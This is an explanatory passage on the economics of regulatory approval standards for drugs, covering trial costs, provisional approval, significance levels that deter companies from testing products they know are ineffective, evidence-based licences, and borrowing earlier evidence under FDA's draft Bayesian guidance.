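These models show that a strict standard can reduce testing, but they don't show how strict real standards are. Economists have studied this mainly in drugs and medical devices. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies as evidence that regulation and testing costs can hold back innovation. One is Sam Peltzman's 1973 study, the best-known work on the 1962 drug amendments, and the other is Grennan and Town's 2020 study of medical devices.

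A fall in the number of new products doesn't by itself show that a standard is too strict. In the table for staged research, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the approval rate, from 53% to 26%, and the regulator's gain rises from 0 to 130. Raising it again to 0.9 more than halves the approval rate, but the gain falls to 95. Counting approvals would show a similar proportional decline in both cases, so researchers also have to estimate how good the missing products would have been.

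Comparing the years before and after 1962 may also misstate the law's effect, because the thalidomide disaster that prompted the law may itself have made companies and doctors more cautious. Comparing places that regulate the same products differently at the same time avoids this problem, though the places may differ in other ways.

Testing also takes time, which can matter as much as the expense. Xu and colleagues draw on work by Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) on cancer trials to argue that companies may skip the large final trials for slow-progressing diseases because these trials have to be long. A drug for such a disease could be profitable once on the market, but the wait makes it a poor investment. A uniform rule that every trial must measure survival would therefore most discourage research on the diseases that patients survive longest.

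### Paying for tests without lowering the cutoff

Suppose the test costs 60, so the applicant will test only at a cutoff of 0.5 or lower. The regulator wants a cutoff of 0.75, at which the applicant expects to earn 40. The regulator therefore needs to make up the difference of 20.

A subsidy of 20 per test lowers the applicant's own cost to 40, so it tests at a cutoff of 0.75, and the regulator gains 200 per 1,000 applications before counting the cost of the subsidy. Longer exclusivity, a period in which no competitor may sell a copy, makes approval more valuable. If approval is worth 150 instead of 100, the applicant expects to earn 150 × 0.4 = 60 and is again willing to test. The extra 50 goes only to the 40% of applicants who win approval, so the average payment is 20 per application, the same as the subsidy, but buyers pay it through higher prices, and only for products that pass.

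Paying only for success also gives the applicant more reason to do the work well. Xu and colleagues note that a company paid up front has little reason to make an effort if it expects little profit from selling the product. This matters most for tropical diseases, because most patients live in poor countries and sales bring almost no profit. For these diseases, they favour combining early research funding with rewards such as guaranteed purchases or sellable vouchers for a faster FDA review. They also note that direct subsidies to drug makers are unpopular.

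Subsidies have another drawback if companies know more about their products than the regulator does. McClellan shows that a higher research cost can then help the regulator, because companies that doubt their own products are less willing to pay it. Tetenov (2014) argues that a strict enough test can deter companies from running a costly trial of a product they know doesn't work. A subsidy that covers most of the trial's cost would weaken this deterrent.

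### Provisional approval

The regulator can also let the applicant sell the product while the test is still running. The FDA does this through accelerated approval, which it used for aducanumab. In 2024 it approved seven new drugs this way, six of them for rare diseases.

In the running example, suppose that sales during the test are worth 20 to the applicant, a fifth of what full approval is worth. These sales cover the applicant's shortfall of 20, so it is willing to test at a cutoff of 0.75. But people use the product during the test, when it has only a 30% chance of being good. At full scale the regulator would lose 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per application, so at a fifth of that scale it loses 0.08, or 80 per 1,000 applications. It gains 200 from the final decision, for a net gain of 120. Without provisional sales, it would have had to lower the cutoff to 0.5 and would have gained nothing.

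Xu and colleagues study how a regulator should choose between these two incentives when it doesn't know what the final trial will cost the company. The regulator can allow provisional sales, perhaps only to some groups of patients. It can also promise what they call leniency, a final cutoff lower than the one it would choose once the results are in. If the trial is probably cheap, the regulator should promise no leniency and allow provisional sales only when the drug is promising enough to justify them. If the trial may be too expensive for the company, the regulator should make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that combines the two incentives as needed.

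They then calibrate the model to the drug market. For one drug whose expected value to patients is below its price, the regulator's payoff is $187 million with neither incentive, $231 million with leniency alone and $270 million with provisional approval alone. Adding leniency to provisional approval does not change the payoff. They estimate a total gain of more than $6 billion over a decade by applying the $83 million gain from provisional approval to each of 79 drugs. This estimate is rough because it treats one set of assumptions as typical of all 79. The comparison between the incentives is more useful, and it suggests that a regulator should usually try provisional approval before lowering the final standard.

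In practice the FDA seems to do both. Xu and colleagues cite a study of 46 cancer drug uses that had moved from provisional to full approval. For 9 of them, the medical literature contained no statistically significant evidence of benefit.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds learning after launch to the earlier model, so the regulator can withdraw a product if the evidence becomes unfavorable. The regulator now commits to two cutoffs, one for approval and one for withdrawal, and the company decides how long to continue its research before launch.

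How strict these cutoffs should be depends on how much of a good product's benefit the company captures as profit. A vaccine also protects people who never buy it, so its maker may give up too early. Henry and colleagues find that the regulator should then be lenient on both approval and withdrawal. If the company captures nearly all the benefit but bears little of the harm from a bad product, it will persist too long with poor candidates, and both cutoffs should be stricter. Making the company liable for harm is a better remedy in that case, because it discourages the excess research directly and lets the regulator set both cutoffs where it would if it controlled the research itself.

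### When the later studies are late

Provisional approval can remove the applicant's reason to finish the test. Suppose the applicant in the running example already has permission to sell. The test still costs 60 and has a 40% chance of bringing full approval, which is worth 100. The applicant would lose 20 on average by running it, so it would rather keep selling and put the test off. The earlier calculation works only if the applicant has to run the test to get or keep its provisional sales.

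Delay also leaves the regulator worse off. If the test takes twice as long and provisional sales are worth 40 to the applicant, the harm from early use doubles to 160 per 1,000 applications, and the regulator's net gain falls from 120 to 40. If the test never finishes, the regulator has in effect approved every application without the test's evidence, and its loss eventually reaches 400. Xu and colleagues' estimate omits this risk because their model assumes the result always arrives on a fixed date. They do cite other research showing that companies may withhold bad news to postpone a withdrawal.

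The 2022 rule requires the confirmatory trial to start before accelerated approval. This prevents companies from getting approval and never starting the trial, but the trial can still be slow. Patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a study in which they might receive a placebo. A deadline helps only if it is short enough to limit the harm, and Biogen had nine years to confirm that aducanumab worked.

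The regulator must also be willing to withdraw a product. According to Xu and colleagues, the FDA eventually withdrew 22% of the drugs it provisionally approved between 2013 and 2017. They calculate that this is about the right rate if the drugs' expected value was zero at the time of approval, so they don't regard the withdrawals as a sign of failure. The rate doesn't show how long the withdrawn drugs had been on sale, which determines how much harm they did.

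Withdrawing approval is harder when undoing what it allowed is expensive. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) examine when a regulator should commit not to revisit a decision, given that new information arrives only after the activity has begun and that the activity is costly to reverse. Such a commitment may be sensible for a company merger, but for a provisionally approved drug it would let the company keep selling even if it never finished the trial.

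## Choosing a significance level that deters bad applications

In most of the examples so far, the applicant knows no more than the regulator. But a company may know from its own research that its product doesn't work and still run the trial, hoping to pass by luck. The regulator can't see what the company knows, but it can set a significance level at which the company would expect to lose money on such a trial.

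Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give an example in which a trial costs $10 million, and 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would earn $5 million on average from applying, which is less than the cost of the trial, so no such company applies. If approval is worth $1 billion, it would earn $50 million on average, so all such companies apply. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective. Lowering the significance level to 0.5% would reduce the average earnings from an ineffective drug to $5 million, and these companies would no longer apply.

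The maker of a bad product expects to gain from running a trial when the significance level times the profit from approval is more than the trial costs. The regulator has to set the level below the cost divided by the profit to deter these applications. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows that a regulator can screen out all the applicants it doesn't want by committing to a test at this ratio. The regulator doesn't need to know how many bad products there are, because their makers choose not to apply.

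The table shows the highest level that deters bluffing, for three trial costs.

| Profit from approval | Trial costs $20 million | Trial costs $50 million | Trial costs $291 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | 5% | 29% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| $100 billion | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.29% |

At the conventional significance level of 2.5%, applicants can expect to make money by testing a product they know is ineffective once the profit from approval exceeds 40 times the cost of the trial. For a $50 million trial, that threshold is $2 billion.

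### Uncertain costs and profits

Bates and colleagues collected the three costs in the table from published estimates for final-stage drug trials. The costs differ by a factor of almost 15, and so do the levels. Tetenov puts the level for an average trial at around 15%, which implies that approval is worth less than seven times the trial's cost. Bates and colleagues use a cost of $50 million and profits of up to $100 billion. They conclude that a single trial at a level of 0.5% only just deters bluffing when the profit is $10 billion.

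The lower costs are more relevant to deterrence than the average cost, which includes the large studies that companies run when they expect to succeed. A company that knows its drug is useless will choose the cheapest trial the regulator accepts, and the result of a small trial also depends more on chance.

Subsidies for testing make bluffing cheaper. If the regulator pays half the cost of a $50 million trial, the highest significance level that deters a bluff worth $1 billion if approved falls from 5% to 2.5%. Provisional approval has a similar effect, because the company keeps its revenue from sales during the trial even if the product fails. If that revenue is $30 million and there is no subsidy, the bluff has a net cost of only $20 million, and the level has to be below 2%.

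One trial can also test a product for several uses. Suppose a $50 million trial tests five uses, each worth $1 billion. A bluffer has five chances to pass for the cost of one trial, so the level for each use has to fall from 5% to 1%. If each use needed its own $50 million trial, the level could stay at 5%. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude more generally that the less the cost of research rises with the number of hypotheses, the more the regulator should tighten the level.

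Relaxing the standard after a failed trial also encourages companies to test drugs they know are useless. Bates and colleagues consider a rule that approves a drug if either of two trials succeeds, which about 5% of useless drugs would pass. They acknowledge that the FDA is usually stricter, but note that it approved aducanumab after one success and one failure. If the two trials cost $50 million together and approval is worth $10 billion, a company could expect to make $444 million under this rule by testing a placebo.

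### Licences that depend on the evidence

A regulator that doesn't know what approval is worth to a company can't calculate the right significance level. Bates and colleagues solve this by capping the company's earnings at an amount that depends on the trial's result. They measure the evidence with an e-value, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is ineffective. The cap is the e-value multiplied by the cost of the trial, so a company with an ineffective product can expect to earn no more than it spent on the trial.

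Suppose a trial costs $10 million and has three possible results:

| Result | Ineffective products | Effective products |
|---|---|---|
| Strong benefit | 1% | 50% |
| Weak benefit | 9% | 40% |
| No benefit | 90% | 10% |

The company proposes a licence before the trial. The regulator accepts any proposal under which an ineffective product would earn at most $10 million on average.

A company with a $1 billion market can ask for a licence that lets it earn $1 billion if its trial gives a strong result and nothing otherwise. If its product is ineffective, it has a 1% chance of a strong result, so it expects to earn $10 million, which only covers the cost of the trial. If the product is effective, it expects to earn $500 million.

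A company with a $100 million market can ask for a licence to earn $100 million after either a strong or a weak result. On average, an ineffective product again earns $10 million and an effective one earns $90 million.

Any single standard would work badly in one of these cases. If the regulator always required a strong result, the effective product with the small market would earn only $50 million on average. If it always accepted a weak one, a bluffer with a $1 billion market would expect to earn $100 million from a $10 million trial.

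In the example, each company's licence amounts to a test at Tetenov's ratio, which is 1% for the large market and 10% for the small one. Bates and colleagues prove that a company with an effective product will generally choose such an all-or-nothing licence if it wants to maximise its average profit. The regulator doesn't need to know the market's size, because the company has no reason to ask for a bigger licence than it can use.

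A licence can also rise gradually with the evidence. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give the example of a licence worth the trial's cost divided by twice the square root of the p-value. For a $10 million trial, a p-value of 0.25 allows $10 million, 0.01 allows $50 million and 0.0001 allows $500 million. An ineffective product earns exactly $10 million on average, which only covers the trial's cost. A licence inversely proportional to the p-value itself would fail because an ineffective product's average earnings would have no limit. Each tenfold drop in the p-value is ten times rarer but would pay ten times as much.

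In Bates and colleagues' model, a regulator that knows nothing about the mix of applicants is safe only if its contracts deter everyone with an ineffective product. This is a modest guarantee, since refusing every application is also safe. They therefore add that the regulator should offer the widest possible choice of safe contracts, so that as many applicants with effective products as possible apply.

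Drug companies can also stop a trial early, when the results look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* extends the contract to this case with a running score. If the product is ineffective, the chance that the score ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, and the chance that it ever reaches 50 is at most 1 in 50. The regulator could let the company earn $50 million when the score reaches 10 and another $250 million when it reaches 50. A bluffer would expect at most $5 million from each, or $10 million in total, no matter when it stopped the trial. This assumes that the company pays the full $10 million at the start. If it could save money by stopping early, bluffing might be profitable.

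The main practical obstacle is that the FDA doesn't cap companies' prices or profits. A cap could also keep an effective drug from some patients, but Bates and colleagues expect this to be rare. An effective product's score grows exponentially with the number of patients in the trial, so a moderately larger trial would raise the cap above the size of the market. The regulator also has to verify what the trial cost. A company that could report a $10 million trial as costing $20 million would double its cap and could profit from applying with a drug it knows is ineffective.

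### The critical p-value

A significance level below the cost-to-profit ratio can do harm because it also deters some companies with good products. Hossain and colleagues count a good product as missed if it fails the test or if its maker never applies. In their model, the company knows how effective its product is and chooses how many patients to enrol.

The critical p-value is the cutoff at which a company whose product is exactly as good as existing ones would break even. If the regulator sets its cutoff below this value, no company with a worse product applies, so there are no wrong approvals. Lowering the cutoff further only makes the regulator miss more good products. Above the critical value, raising the cutoff lets in more bad products but misses fewer good ones. The best cutoff is therefore at or above the critical value, and how far above depends on how harmful wrong approvals are.

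In the model, companies with bad products run the smallest trial allowed, so a minimum trial size also deters them. If the minimum raises the cost of the cheapest trial from $50 million to $100 million, the highest significance level that deters a bad application worth $1 billion if approved rises from 5% to 10%.

A regulator can't judge its cutoff by how often good products fail their trials. When the cutoff is very strict, only makers of the best products apply, and most of their products pass. If the regulator relaxes the cutoff, makers of products only slightly better than existing ones also apply, and these products fail more often. The failure rate among good products that apply can therefore rise even though the regulator is missing fewer good products overall.

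Hossain and colleagues then estimate the critical value for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines from public data. In each category, the critical value for a drug with about the median revenue is close to the common cutoff of 0.05. For heart drugs, the median fixed cost of $141 million is 4% of the median revenue of $3.56 billion, and adding the cost of enrolling patients brings the ratio closer to 5%. For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, the critical value is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the 0.05 cutoff may keep out effective drugs with smaller markets.

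The match with 0.05 is weak evidence that the FDA's standard is about right. The calculation includes research and development in fixed costs, but a company deciding whether to test a failed drug has already spent that money. The company compares only the cost of the trial with the possible profit, so deterring it requires a lower significance level. The p-value in the calculation also counts only errors in the drug's favour, for which the FDA's usual cutoff is 0.025. On the other hand, the calculation uses revenue where the condition requires profit, which makes bluffing look more attractive than it is.

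### Applicants who are unsure of their product

Few companies know for certain that their product doesn't work. Suppose a trial costs $50 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and 2.5% of ineffective products and 90% of effective ones pass. A company that is sure its product is ineffective expects to earn $25 million from applying, which is less than the trial costs, so it doesn't apply. A company that gives its product a 3% chance of working has a 5.1% chance of approval and expects to earn $51 million, so it applies. If every applicant were like this one, 47% of approved products would be ineffective.

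*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* gives a formula for the highest possible false-positive share when companies apply only if they expect to gain. In this example, it is 49% at a significance level of 2.5%. To be sure of not losing from approvals, the regulator needs this share to be at most 1 minus its indifference point. A level of 2.5% is therefore just strict enough if the indifference point is 0.5. If it is 0.75, the level must be about 1.3%, assuming that companies enlarge their trials to keep the power at 90%. Deterring companies that are unsure of their product thus usually takes a stricter level than Tetenov's ratio, which is 5% here.

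The formula can also allow for companies that dislike risk, meaning they prefer a guaranteed sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. The next table gives the highest possible false-positive share for a company with $5 billion considering a $200 million trial. An ineffective drug would earn the company $800 million if approved, a figure that allows for the fact that doctors and insurers might be less willing to use or pay for it.

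| Ineffective drugs that pass | Profit from an effective drug | Company indifferent to risk | Company strongly averse to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 billion | 2% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | $25 billion | 39% | 23% |
| 0.5% | $50 billion | 56% | 31% |
| 5% | $1 billion | 20% | 19% |
| 5% | $25 billion | 89% | 78% |

None of these companies would test a drug it knew to be ineffective. Even at a significance level of 5%, the trial would cost $200 million and earn only $40 million on average. The high shares come from drugs that are unlikely to work, since a small chance of making $25 billion is enough to justify a trial. Risk aversion makes such trials less attractive, so it matters most when the possible profit is large.

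These figures are upper limits, reached only if almost every applicant is close to not applying. A drug that is unlikely to work can also be well worth testing. Companies could still test very profitable drugs under a stricter significance level because they can afford larger trials. Lowering the level from 2.5% to 0.5% while keeping power at 90% takes about 42% more patients.

The regulator could use a looser significance level for risk-averse companies, but it would have to know how risk-averse they are. If it wrongly treats a cautious company as indifferent to risk, it may choose a level so strict that the company never applies, however good its product. A start-up whose investors can lose only what they put in may be less cautious than the model assumes.

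### Liability and reputation

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out other deterrents. A company that sells an ineffective drug may face lawsuits and lose the trust of doctors, insurers and the regulator.

These penalties have to be very large to replace a strict significance level, because a bluffer pays them only if it wins approval. Suppose a trial costs $50 million, approval is worth $10 billion and the level is 2.5%. The bluff brings in $250 million on average, before subtracting the cost of the trial. To make it unprofitable, lawsuits and lost sales would have to reduce the value of approval by $8 billion, which requires someone to find out that the drug doesn't work.

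Hossain and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue because doctors and continued monitoring would reveal that it doesn't work. Their argument is more plausible for a drug whose effect shows within weeks than for one that slows a disease over many years.

### Good products with small markets

Suppose the applicant who thinks its product has a 30% chance of being good faces a $50 million trial with 90% power at a level of 2.5%. It has a 29% chance of winning approval, so it applies if approval is worth at least $174 million. If the regulator lowers the level to 0.5% and the trial stays the same size, the power falls to 75%, and approval has to be worth about $220 million. Products worth between $174 million and $220 million then go untested. The stricter level doesn't deter any bluffers in this range, because bluffing would be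 unprofitable even at a level of 20%.

A looser level would bring in more of these products. At 10%, the same trial has a power of 97.5%, and the applicant tests if approval is worth at least $138 million. If a product is worth $150 million and the regulator's gains and losses are as in the running example, the applicant doesn't test at a level of 2.5%, so the regulator gains nothing. At 10%, the applicant tests and the regulator gains about 220 per 1,000 applications. But for a product worth $1 billion, loosening the level from 2.5% to 10% would lower the regulator's gain by 30 per 1,000 and make bluffing profitable.

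This supports a looser significance level for products with small markets, as Hossain and colleagues and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* both suggest. But if the level depends on forecast profit, every applicant has a reason to understate it. The regulator could limit the earnings of any product approved at the looser level, as an e-value licence does. It could also base the level on the number of patients with the disease, which is harder to misstate, although a high price can make a treatment for even a rare disease very profitable.

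## Using earlier evidence in the approval standard

A regulator can also vary the significance level according to how likely a product was to work before its trial began. The false-positive share depends on this prior, as well as on the significance level and the power:

false-positive share = (1 − prior) × level ÷ [(1 − prior) × level + prior × power]

The first part counts the bad products that pass, and the part in square brackets counts everything that passes. If one product in ten works, 1,000 trials at FDA's usual significance level of 2.5% and a power of 90% produce 90 correct passes and about 22 wrong ones, so 20% of the products that pass are bad. If half of the products work, the share is 2.7%.

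| Prior | False-positive share at a level of 2.5% | Level needed for a share of 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.28% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

A single p-value cutoff is therefore a much weaker standard for long shots than for products that already looked promising. Holding both to an equally strong standard would cost the makers of long shots more, because they would need larger trials. For a product with a one-in-ten prior chance of working, the significance level would fall from 2.5% to 0.28%, and a trial would need about 56% more patients to keep its power at 90%.

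These shares are averages over all the products that pass, and a product that only just passes is more likely to be ineffective than the average suggests. If a drug has either no effect or the effect that the trial was designed to detect, a p-value of 2.5% is only three times as likely when the drug works as when it doesn't. A drug with that p-value has a 25% chance of being ineffective if the prior probability that it works is one half, and a 75% chance if the prior is one in ten. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, consider the probability at the observed p-value more relevant than the average, because the regulator sees the exact result.

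### Combining a new trial with an earlier one

Statisticians often report a result as a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 2.5%. If a new trial gives a z-score of 1.5, the p-value is 6.7% and the drug fails.

A Bayesian analysis combines the trial's data with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible size of effect. A flat prior treats all sizes, positive or negative, as equally likely. With this prior, the posterior probability that the drug has any benefit is 93.3%, which is 1 minus the p-value.

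Suppose the company also ran an earlier study of the same size, with a z-score of 2. Using that study as the prior is equivalent to pooling the patients from both studies. The combined z-score is (1.5 + 2)/√2 = 2.47, and the posterior rises to 99.3%. If the regulator requires 97.5%, the drug passes. A regulator that ignored the earlier study might make the company recruit more patients even though the existing data already meet the standard.

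The calculation goes wrong if the company picked the earlier study because it succeeded. Suppose there was a second early study of the same size, with a z-score of −1. Pooling all three gives a posterior of 92.5%, slightly lower than the new trial gives alone. Leaving out the second study raises the posterior to 99.3%. A drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing when the company pools its new trial with its only earlier study. If the company runs five early studies and uses the best one, the chance rises to 9%.

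Selection can mislead even when the company hides nothing. Companies usually start a large trial only if the early results were good, and a flat prior doesn't account for how many similar drugs don't work. Suppose one candidate in ten works, and a drug that works has an average z-score of 2 in studies of this size. After two studies with scores of 2 and 1.5, the probability that the drug works is 69%. If half the candidates work, the probability is 95%. The earlier study is useful in both cases, but the regulator also needs to know how often drugs like this one fail.

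### FDA's draft guidance

FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials in January 2026. It had issued similar guidance for medical devices in 2010, and drug companies wanted to know what to expect if they proposed a Bayesian trial, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The drug guidance was still a draft in June, when Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) covered it, and FDA doesn't appear to have finalised it since.

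The usual success criterion in the FDA draft is Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the true effect of the drug, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability the result must exceed. In the pooling example, a was 0 and c was 0.975. Suppose the new trial found an improvement of 3 points on a symptom scale and the earlier one found 4 points, each with a standard error of 2. The drug passes if a is 0, because the posterior probability of any benefit is 99.3%, but it fails if a is 1, because the probability of a benefit above 1 point is only 96.1%.

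FDA describes three ways to choose these numbers.

1. The company can calibrate them to the type I error rate, which is the chance that a drug with no effect passes. For a single analysis with a flat prior, a c of 0.975 gives the conventional 2.5%. If the company checks the results several times during the trial, c has to be higher, and simulations show by how much. FDA considers this approach suitable for trials that use Bayesian methods to manage a complex design without bringing in outside evidence.

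2. The regulator can read the posterior directly. If the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, a posterior of 0.98 means that the drug has a 2% chance of being ineffective. The regulator then decides whether 2% is small enough for this disease.

3. The regulator can weigh the losses from the two kinds of error, as it does to find its indifference point, and choose the criterion with the lowest expected loss.

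Calibration and direct reading can give opposite answers when there is earlier evidence. After an earlier study with a z-score of 2, a new trial of the same size needs a z-score of only 0.77 to bring the posterior probability to 97.5%. A drug with no effect reaches that score 22% of the time, far above the conventional error rate.

FDA advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows from earlier evidence. The prior assumes that the drug has some effect, so FDA considers it inconsistent to judge the prior by what happens when the drug has no effect. In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University who advises FDA, likewise judges a Bayesian trial by how often its positive results are wrong. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), he also objects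 to tying Bayesian rules to the type I error rate at all.

This argument is sound if both sides believe the prior, but weaker if the company privately suspects its earlier success was luck. With a 22% chance of passing, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect to profit from a $50 million trial if approval is worth more than about $227 million. At the conventional level, approval would have to be worth more than $2 billion. A regulator that wants to deter bluffing therefore still needs to know the type I error rate, even if it bases its decision on the posterior.

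#### Testing the prior before the trial

FDA distinguishes two kinds of prior. The company uses the analysis prior to interpret the trial's data, and must fix it in advance. It uses design priors to find out how the trial would perform under different possible true effects. A simulation draws a true effect from a design prior, generates trial data, analyses them with the analysis prior, and records whether the conclusion was correct.

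Design priors matter most when they are less favourable than the analysis prior. In the table at the start of this section, the same trial has a false-positive share of 2.7% under a prior of one half and 20% under a prior of one in ten. FDA asks companies to consider both pessimistic and optimistic design priors.

The analysis prior can be sceptical, meaning it treats large effects as unlikely. FDA suggests this when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed. If a sceptical prior is centred on zero and carries as much weight as the trial, the trial needs a z-score of 2.77 to bring the posterior probability of a positive effect to 97.5%. This corresponds to a p-value of 0.28%, the same level shown in the table for a prior of one in ten. FDA acknowledges that sceptical priors haven't been standard practice in drug development. An applicant has little reason to propose one, so the regulator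 would probably have to ask for it.

A strong favourable prior can also outweigh a disappointing trial. If the earlier study had a z-score of 3.5 and the new one has a z-score of −0.5, the pooled posterior is still 98.3%, even though patients in the new trial did slightly worse on the drug. FDA calls this a prior-data conflict and asks companies to simulate how their analysis would handle it.

The usual remedy is to discount the earlier evidence. One method counts each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one. In the first pooling example, with z-scores of 2 and 1.5, the result depends on that fraction:

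| Weight on each earlier patient | Posterior probability of benefit | Passes at 97.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | No |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | No |
| 0.5 | 97.9% | Yes |
| 1 | 99.3% | Yes |

The drug passes if the weight given to the earlier study is above about 0.42. The new trial can't show whether 0.4 or 0.5 is right, so the choice has to be based on how similar the two studies were. It also has to be made before the result is known, or the company can pick a weight that makes the drug pass.

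Other methods automatically reduce the weight given to the earlier study when the new results disagree with it. A mixture prior, for example, combines a prior based on the earlier study with one that contains almost no information. The analysis relies on the first if the new results resemble the old ones, and shifts towards the second if they don't. This protects better against conflict between the studies, but the company still has to choose the starting weight of each part.

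FDA's main example of borrowing from an earlier trial is Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeat infections with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The company tested it against placebo in a randomised phase 3 trial, and the main analysis formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial. This is one of the easier cases for borrowing because both trials tested the same product and had placebo groups. FDA approved Rebyota in 2022, which shows that it will accept such an analysis, but a single approval can't show whether borrowing leads to more correct decisions.

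### Setting the level by the harm of each error

The best significance level depends on the harm from each kind of error as well as on the prior. Suppose half of the drugs work, and the trial is the earlier one with 90% power at a level of 2.5%. That level minimises the expected loss if approving an ineffective drug is three times as harmful as refusing an effective one. The best level for the same trial rises to 18% if refusing an effective drug is ten times as harmful as approving an ineffective one, and falls to 1% if the reverse is true.

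In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated such levels for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. They used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from the two errors, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. The best level for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so by this measure FDA's standard of 2.5% is too strict. The standard is too lenient by the same measure for prostate cancer, which is less deadly and had a best level between 1.2% and 1.5%.

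An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It also explains how trial size is set in the model. A larger trial can expose more patients to ineffective treatment, which counts as harm. But when more people have the disease, a wrong decision harms more of them, so the trial should be larger.

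The case for a loose level is strongest when patients have nothing else to try. Montazerhodjat and Lo cite an American Cancer Society figure that only 1% of patients with the most advanced stage of pancreatic cancer survived for five years.

The model is less convincing as a guide to how companies would respond. It assumes a fixed prior probability that the drug works, but a looser level would attract worse drugs. At a level of 25%, the maker of a useless drug could profit from a $50 million trial if approval were worth more than $200 million. In the example trial, 20% of approved drugs would be ineffective if half of the drugs tested worked, and 69% would be if only one in ten did. The model also measures harm in terms of health, which doesn't necessarily include what patients and insurers spend on drugs that don't work. A regulator could still relax the level for the deadliest diseases,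 but probably not as far as 25% without another way to keep bad drugs out.

### The dispute over who chooses the prior

In the running example, the prior is 0.3 and the regulator approves at a posterior of 0.5. If the applicant persuades the regulator that the prior is 0.4, it can design a test that two-thirds of bad products pass, and a pass will still appear to bring the posterior to 0.5. The approval rate rises from 60% to 77%. The regulator believes it is breaking even, but it loses 167 per 1,000 applications. If the regulator had committed to a cutoff of 0.75, the same exaggeration would reduce its gain from 200 to 144.

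Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, fears that companies will use priors in this way. He told Undark that statisticians have no standard definition of a "weakly informative" prior, which is supposed to have little influence on the result. He has reviewed studies that used this label for priors that strongly favoured a particular outcome. FDA could set limits on such priors, but Greenland points out that it has made exceptions to its own guidelines before.

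Supporters reply that refusing to use earlier evidence also harms patients. Children are the clearest case because they tend to be healthier than adults and few are available for trials. Doctors give children many drugs that FDA has approved only for adults, so requiring a full-size trial that nobody will run doesn't protect children from untested treatments. Anna Heath, a statistician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, told Undark that borrowing from adult data allows greater confidence in a small trial. FDA reviewers accepted such borrowing in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs for children, empagliflozin and linagliptin. They judged that type 2 diabetes works similarly in children and adults, although it progresses differently.

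A children's trial that borrows adult data still needs to discount that data. FDA notes that the adult results alone would often meet the usual success criterion, so without a discount the drug could pass regardless of the children's results.

Another reply, made in *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), is that conventional trials also depend on prior information, because companies use it to decide how many patients to enrol. Ji adds that a Bayesian analysis states its assumptions openly, so reviewers can challenge them. The first point is weaker than the second because the two uses of prior information carry different risks. If a company is too optimistic when it plans a conventional trial, the trial will be too small and an effective drug may fail, whereas optimism in the prior used for a Bayesian analysis can get an ineffective drug approved.

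FDA's safeguards are mostly about disclosure. It recommends that companies set their criteria for including studies before searching for them, explain why they excluded any source, and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. It also sees an advantage in choosing the borrowing method before anyone involved knows the earlier results. That is feasible for other people's trials that are still running, but a company usually knows the results of its own completed studies, so it can write criteria in advance that still favour the ones that succeeded. A complete list of the company's earlier studies would help more, because the regulator could then check which ones it had left out.

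When a prior is too influential, the regulator can ask for a larger discount on the earlier evidence, a stricter success criterion or a bigger trial. Teaching slides from UCSF's *American Course on Drug Development* list all three. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial* (2023) proposes a minimum number of patients before the first interim analysis, because the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. A bigger trial is the safest remedy when the two sides disagree about the prior, but it gives up some of the savings that made borrowing attractive.

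### Inferring the prior from what the applicant pays

The regulator can also judge an applicant's confidence in its product by what the applicant is willing to spend, rather than by what it claims. Bates and colleagues note that a company has no reason to pay for a trial unless it expects to recover the cost. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the company must believe that it has at least a 5% chance of approval. At a significance level of 0.5%, ineffective products can account for at most 0.5 percentage points of that chance, so no more than a tenth of approved products should be ineffective.

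In general, the false-positive share is at most the significance level times the profit from approval, divided by the cost of the trial. The next table applies the same reasoning to a trial with a 2.5% significance level and 90% power, and shows the lowest prior at which the company would break even.

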